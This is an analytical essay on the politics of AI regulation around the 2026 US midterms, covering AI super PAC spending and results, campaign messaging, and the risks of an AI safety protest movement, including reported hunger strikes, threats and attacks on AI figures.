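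The attack may have helped, but Andrews had other advantages. Bowman and Shabad (2026) reported in *Top Republican super PAC pledges $5 million for South Carolina Senate race* that since the start of September her campaign had spent $6.1 million on advertisements, outside Republican groups $687,000, and Graham's own campaign almost nothing. The country was also moving towards the Democrats. They won the Senate seat in Kansas, another very Republican state, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, and the one in Texas, where White reports crypto money but no AI money. Democrats could evidently win such states without an AI super PAC to run against.

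### Results in safe and competitive seats

The day after the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost, according to a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Public First had won every race it entered except the one in Manhattan.

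Such records mean little if a network mostly supports favourites. Suppose it gives $100,000 to each of 50 candidates who are certain to win and $10 million to one who loses. It can advertise a 98% success rate even though two-thirds of its money went to the loser. White's tracker records whether the industry got the result it wanted, but not whether its spending affected that result.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), her fuller count of 13 November, found that the two industries' super PACs won every race they were expected to win, but that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates. The clearest figures cover only crypto. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, but about half of its $154.5 million backed candidates who lost. Its spokesman instead cited victories in 86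 of 93 races, "a roughly 92% success rate". Brown, whose earlier defeat had made Fairshake feared, returned to the Senate although crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him.

The next table shows the main AI spending, excluding crypto money, in the contested races that *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed as decided by the morning after. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group separate from both networks, and Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

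| Race | AI group and amount | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million | Elect Graham (Republican) | Failed |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Elect Rogers (Republican) | Failed |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Re-elect Collins (Republican) | Failed |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Elect Hinson (Republican) | Failed |
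| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Elect Marques (Republican) | Failed |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Elect Buckhout (Republican) | Failed |
| North Carolina 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Defeat Buckhout | Succeeded |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 | Defeat Evans (Republican) | Succeeded |
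| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Re-elect Ricketts (Republican) | Succeeded |

Party explains these results almost as well as the theory that voters punished candidates backed by opponents of regulation and rewarded the other side. Groups that supported a Republican failed in six cases out of seven, and groups that opposed one succeeded both times. Public First failed in Alabama even though it wants stricter rules. Leading the Future and Alliance for a Better Future supported only Republicans in these races, so the results don't show how a Democrat with their backing would have done in a close general election. Democrats won control of Congress that year, and most Republicans in close races would probably have lost with any donor.

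### What the advertisements talked about

AI and crypto groups usually advertised on other issues. In the Illinois primaries in March, according to Fortune (2026), they paid for television spots and leaflets that rarely mentioned either technology and instead promised that their candidates would fight Trump and support liberal policies. In Kansas, however, Alliance for a Better Future supported a losing candidate with an advertisement that praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit.

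The groups' silence about AI suggests that they didn't expect it to win votes, even though they believe that AI will save the world. Their judgement carries some weight because they had the money to test messages before paying to broadcast them. But their silence doesn't prove that they feared the subject. An advertiser with thirty seconds will choose the issue that moves the most votes, and in a Democratic primary that was likely to be Trump, whatever people thought of AI. Crypto groups had also kept quiet about crypto in 2024, when they were winning.

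The other side's advertisements are stronger evidence, because candidates chose to bring up technology. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns used messages about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to believe that the message wins. Its count also covers much more than AI, but even half as many races would be a striking change.

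Most of these advertisements linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some called for a pause on new data centres, some discussed children or the denial of medical claims, and some warned of AI's dangers. One in North Carolina attacked Buckhout just for having an AI super PAC's support. In a survey of over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said such support would make them less likely to choose a candidate. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the survey, and people who hear a single fact about a candidate usually give it more weight than they would in a real election. The answers still help explain why a campaign would pay to tell voters where its opponent's money came from.

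Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Winning candidates therefore have a clear reason to act on electricity bills and campaign finance, but a much weaker reason to act on extinction risk, which few of them had mentioned.

### Money as a threat to legislators

Leading the Future could lose most of its close races and still get what it wants, if legislators decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. One observer told Fortune that these networks spend partly to signal to other politicians. Suppose 20 members of Congress are considering a strict AI bill, the network can afford to attack one of them, and an attack lowers that member's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. If it picks its target at random, each member risks half a point on average and will probably ignore the threat. If it always attacks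 the bill's author, the author risks the full 10 points, and the bill won't be introduced unless someone accepts that risk. The network targeted Bores, who had written a bill, which suggests it understood this.

This kind of influence is hard to measure because nobody can count the bills that politicians were too afraid to write. But it depends on fear, and the elections gave politicians less to fear. White makes this argument about crypto after Brown's victory. It applies to AI too, since Andrews attacked her opponent for having the network's support. However, Bores lost, and a cautious legislator may remember that better than the reasons for it. Criticising technology companies in an advertisement is also much easier than writing a law that they would fight.

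The network's backers may have lost some confidence in it. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Public First claimed that Leading the Future's biggest backers were "walking away". Altman doesn't run the network and Public First is its rival, so neither is a reliable guide to what Andreessen and Horowitz will do. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres. The network might also have held back to avoid making enemies while control of Congress was uncertain, or to save money for later. It had just over $20 million left at the end of the elections.

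Its donors were already funding other kinds of campaign. In September 2026 Moore reported that a non-profit backed by Andreessen and Brockman claimed to have $50 million to promote data centres in the states, starting with three where elections are usually close. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 local and state measures on the ballot in November. But legislative committees and regulators make most decisions about data centres and AI, with few voters watching. Culpepper's research suggests that investors' money would have more influence there.

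## How a public campaign can backfire

If investors have the most influence where few voters are watching, advocates have a good reason to keep the public's attention on AI. But a public campaign can hurt its own cause. New supporters may replace its demands with simpler ones. One party may adopt the issue and drive the other away, and people may commit violence in the campaign's name. The investors and libertarians it bypasses may also oppose it more strongly.

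### Capture by simpler grievances

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, September 2025) argues that a mass movement would probably do more harm than good. Leicht doubts that complicated arguments about losing control of AI can draw large crowds to protests. Organisers would therefore have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or technology companies in general, and these people could take over the movement. Suppose 50 members of a 100-person campaign fear for their jobs, 40 oppose a local data centre and 10 fear extinction. If the government pays for retraining and moves the data centre, 90 members could leave satisfied. The other 10 would lose most of their allies without any reduction in the risk of extinction.

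Leicht also thinks AI policy changes too fast for a movement to follow. Some early proposals applied to any model whose training took more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He considers such a rule unworkable now, partly because developers have shifted computing power from training models to running them. A few experts can change their proposal in a week, but people who have marched for a slogan may see the change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could track progress by counting road deaths. An AI movement has no similar measure of whether the risk of extinction has fallen, so it has no agreed way to tell when to change its demands.

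The elections of 2026 partly bear him out, since winning candidates who attacked technology companies had rarely mentioned extinction.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, is more hopeful. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) found that the movement is small and split between people who work on present harms and people who fear extinction, and called for more coordination. Rogers used the climate movement to explain how this might work in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Some climate groups try to change how everyone thinks, while others protest, buy shares in energy companies or support green candidates. They disagree about a lot, but she thinks their shared goal of slowing and reversing global warming holds the movement together.

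AI campaigners have no such goal yet. Rogers wondered whether they could ever agree on one, and suggested that the groups meet regularly to look for it. The lab's article *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025) recommends linking Hollywood writers' strikes, wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition and insiders' warnings of extinction. That would give people a common opponent, but a screenwriter and an alignment researcher could still want different laws. Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism for AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm such an alliance. His example was data centres' water use, on which the two sides already disagree.

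Parents, office workers and people who fear extinction might all support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards. In September 2026, 86% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that companies should have to meet such standards, even if this slows development. The demand would also meet Leicht's objection about changing policies, because campaigners could ask for a body that updates the standards and whose staff set the technical thresholds. But a legislature could satisfy the demand with standards that cover chatbots for children and ignore loss of control. Leicht expects this kind of result because politicians can answer a vague demand with a law that does little about the main danger.

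Alex McCoy of Humans First, the group behind the conservative letter to Trump, replies that Congress will pass AI laws anyway and that whoever has organised voters will shape them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. If so, people who fear extinction may need allies to get it discussed at all. Leicht doesn't reject allies but would prefer many separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Groups that stay separate can't take over one another's movements, but they also have no obligation to help with one another's causes.

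### How an issue becomes a party badge

In the late 1990s, Gallup found that just under half of both Democrats and Republicans thought global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. Most people don't have time to study the evidence, so they rely on politicians they trust. Al Gore, a Democrat, became the best-known climate campaigner, and the main remedies were taxes and regulations that Republicans already disliked. It then became politically risky for Republican politicians to agree with him. In 2008, Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared in an advertisement with Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, calling for action on climate change. Three years later, while running for president, he called appearing in it the dumbest thing he had done in years.

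Once an issue divides people in this way, more information may not help. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues found that the Americans who knew most about science and were best with numbers were the most divided over climate change. They seemed to use their skills to defend the view that people like them already held. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that the AI movement must avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

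Republicans were at first more concerned about AI than Democrats were. In 2021 and 2023, the share who were more concerned than excited about it was about 15 points higher among Republicans, according to Tech Brew (2025). By 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. In 2026 polls on AI's pace and risks, Democrats were the more concerned party.

In YouGov's polling since 2023, liberals and conservatives split over the risk of extinction from AI almost entirely because liberals grew more worried. Conservatives' worry held steady, so liberals' belief in the danger had not yet led conservatives to reject it.

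Safety campaigners may not have caused the partisan split over AI. In a survey reported by the Washington Times (2026), Republicans and Democrats rated AI companies about equally in 2024. By May 2026 Republicans' ratings had risen and Democrats' had fallen sharply. The newspaper connected this with the arrival of an administration that favoured AI and deregulation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had also become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. People tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it, so some of the Democrats' worry may be about Trump and his allies in the industry, and it could fade under a Democratic president.

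So far neither party owns the issue. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, and most Republican voters still want stricter regulation. Some campaigners are trying to keep it that way. McCoy's job at Humans First, for example, is to recruit people on the left to a group best known for its conservative supporters.

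Being associated with one party has some advantages for a cause. Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history in 2022 without any Republican votes, which they would hardly have done if their voters had not cared about the issue. But a Republican Congress cut back much of that law in 2025. Democrats won control of Congress in 2026, but Trump can still veto their bills, so an AI law that only Democrats support would probably have to wait until at least 2029. Polarisation is therefore a bigger concern for someone who expects dangerous AI within three years than for someone who expects it in thirty.

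### When confrontation helps moderates

A radical flank is the most confrontational part of a movement. It can help moderates by drawing attention to the issue and making them look reasonable by comparison. It can also hurt them if the public blames the whole movement for what a few people do.

Social Change Lab's example of the first effect is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the blockades, and the group said they had failed. But according to Transformer, the lab credits them with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. This case is hard to interpret because energy prices rose steeply that winter, which would have interested people in insulation anyway. The lab also wants an AI protest movement to exist, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether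 protest works.

Experiments avoid the problem of energy prices. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described movements with a moderate and a radical faction to 2,772 people. Participants supported the moderates more when the radicals used extreme tactics, because the moderates then seemed less radical. Extreme demands did not have this effect. Leicht accepts that such research shows radicals can help moderates, but only if people clearly distinguish the two. He thinks that would be very unlikely in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both and few people can tell the groups apart.

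A campaign is more likely to backfire if it turns violent. The political scientist Omar Wasow compared American counties near civil rights protests in the 1960s. Peaceful protests raised the Democratic vote among white people nearby, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

### Hunger strikes, threats and attacks

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI began a year later, when two activists left over this rule. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman, "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). Stop AI's methods have included locking the front doors of OpenAI's office.

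In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco, while Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi had attended a brief PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting, while the other two continued. The strikes attracted press coverage, but neither company stopped its work.

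Two months later, on 21 November, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. According to WIRED, the police had received a call about threats near the building, and the company believed that a man from Stop AI wanted to harm its employees. The man was the group's other founder. Stop AI said that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. It had expelled him and warned the police, and it alerted the AI companies when he disappeared. He was still missing in April 2026.

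On 10 April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Fortune (2026) reports that police arrested a 20-year-old, and that a federal complaint alleges he meant to kill Altman and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Two days later someone fired shots at the house, and police arrested people who reportedly had no connection with the first suspect. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) reports that someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Only the Molotov attack has a known link to fear of extinction, which the suspect had written about online.

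Both protest groups condemned the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) disclosed that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the answer was yes.

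Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He pointed out that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. PauseAI similarly argues that frightened people look for ways to act, and that without a peaceful movement some of them will act alone.

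Both sides could be right. Quinnipiac's September poll implies that about 100 million American adults were very concerned about human survival. If one in ten million of them turned to violence, there would be ten attackers. A campaign that frightens more people raises the number of potential attackers, while one that gives them something useful to do may lower the share who attack. Nobody has measured either effect. Transformer observes that decades of warnings about climate change have led to few attacks on oil executives, which suggests that fear of catastrophe alone seldom makes people violent. But someone who expects to die within a few years may feel more desperate than someone worried about harm at the end of the century.

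One risk campaigners can control is what they say. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, dismissed its director of public engagement just over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut them down.

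Protests continued after the attacks. In August 2026 police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). In September protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, 2026). On 19 November, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI, and police arrested four who had blocked the entrance (The San Francisco Focal, *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026). On 2 December a 22-year-old was on the tenth day of a hunger strike there. Pho notes that most AI safety advocates remain much less willing to take drastic measures than their warnings of an apocalypse suggest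 (*From hunger strikes to human barricades*, 2026).

The violence has not visibly reduced public concern about AI. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good barely changed between March and September 2026, although the attacks on Altman's home took place in between. But this figure measures opinion of AI, and people could fear AI and still distrust the groups that protest against it. Some people outside the industry celebrated the attack online. This is unlikely to help moderates, because politicians may avoid meeting anyone whom voters associate with the attack.

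### Backlash from people the campaign bypasses

The alarm of September 2026 soon produced a reaction. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) argued that rushed regulation is bad regulation, and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. Lind sees AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, so no single law could fit them all. Relying on each industry's laws is reasonable for a faulty medical device, but a system that escapes its developer's control doesn't belong to any one industry. Lind also claims the support of Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. But Khan only wanted the government to enforce existing laws alongside any new efforts, which is compatible with passing new ones.

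In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) called the warnings irresponsible and proposed treating AI researchers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". Sharp's best evidence is a record of false alarms. In 2019, for example, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI thought that GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's free chatbots, might be too dangerous to release. Each warning that comes to nothing makes the next one less credible, and more people will remember the warnings made in a public campaign. Sharp also calls the fears vague and impossible to disprove, but Amodei gave a warning that can be checked on 12 September, when he said that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If agents remain far from that ability in September 2027, critics will have another false alarm to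 cite.

Writing from the left in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found it suspicious that company heads were warning of extinction just as opposition to data centres was growing. Voters still turned against data centres in November's ballot measures, so any attempt to distract them failed. The Zurich experiments had also found no such distraction.

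None of these three writers speaks for the groups that public outreach bypasses. Lind, for example, has criticised libertarians for years. How investors react depends partly on what they stand to lose. Suppose a strict AI law would cost an investor $10 billion and has a 10% chance of passing. The expected cost is $1 billion, so the investor should refuse a compromise that costs $2 billion. If public alarm raises the chance to 50%, the expected cost is $5 billion and the investor should accept the compromise. But if $1 billion of lobbying could cut the chance from 50% to 5%, fighting the law would have an expected total cost of only $1.5 billion. Alarm therefore makes investors bargain only when they expect fighting the law to cost more than the compromise.

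A libertarian who objects on principle has less reason to negotiate. Public alarm would confirm Thiel's fear of a world state. Ball would probably see it as another reason for libertarians to negotiate.

The events of 2026 fit both predictions. Nvidia and Meta, which had resisted the warnings, signed the September accord within weeks, but the accord's terms were mild, and Nvidia and Meta are companies rather than investors. According to Transformer, Andreessen has dismissed efforts to publicise AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money", though his own political network includes a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. He was already hostile in 2023, so public alarm can't have created his opposition. No published survey appears to have asked investors or libertarians the same questions before and after September, and the reactions of a few famous people aren't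 enough to show how the rest reacted.

Andreessen's accusation could still do damage. Some AI safety groups sponsor social media posts and work with popular video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required members to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. Politicians take 5,000 protesters seriously because they may represent many more voters. If donors recruited the protesters, Leicht argues, politicians will stop treating them as a sign of public opinion, and may dismiss spontaneous protests too. He thinks the campaign against the ban on state AI laws succeeded in 2025 partly because nobody could plausibly claim that donors had recruited its supporters. Advocates can limit the damage by disclosing their funders and citing polls of randomly chosen people, which donors can't fill with their own supporters.

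### Dangers of elite outreach

Persuading powerful people can backfire too. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) explained to a mostly educated audience why advanced AI might destroy humanity, and it helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. People who believe that AI will be immensely powerful may decide to build it before someone less careful does. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts, Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared this to the three biggest oil companies all having founders who were very worried about climate change, which would make an observer suspect that something had gone wrong.

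Organisations that rely on a few donors can also lose their money and reputation suddenly. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a major donor to AI safety until FTX collapsed in November 2022. The staff of his foundation resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Leicht thinks the scandal hurt the whole field, and reports that senior Trump officials readily dismiss advice they can trace to the field's main funders. A grassroots campaign can depend on a rich organisation as much as a think tank does. The Future of Life Institute, for example, is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman.

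Advocates who work closely with AI companies may help them deflect criticism. Critics accuse a company of "safetywashing" when it points to its safety research while continuing to build more powerful systems as fast as it can. The research may be useful, and companies have given safety teams significant computing power. But an advocate who needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to criticise it gently. De Simone thinks some people in AI safety are wrong to divide the companies into good and bad when all of them are in the same race.

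Private persuasion also tends to produce decisions that the next government can cancel. Advocates' work with officials contributed to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and by late 2025 was preparing to weaken and delay it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has survived a change of government, perhaps because it burdens companies little and gives ministers expertise they would otherwise lack. A law is harder to cancel than an order, especially if voters would notice its repeal. The September accord is weaker than either, because it consists of promises by six companies to a president who must leave office in January 2029.
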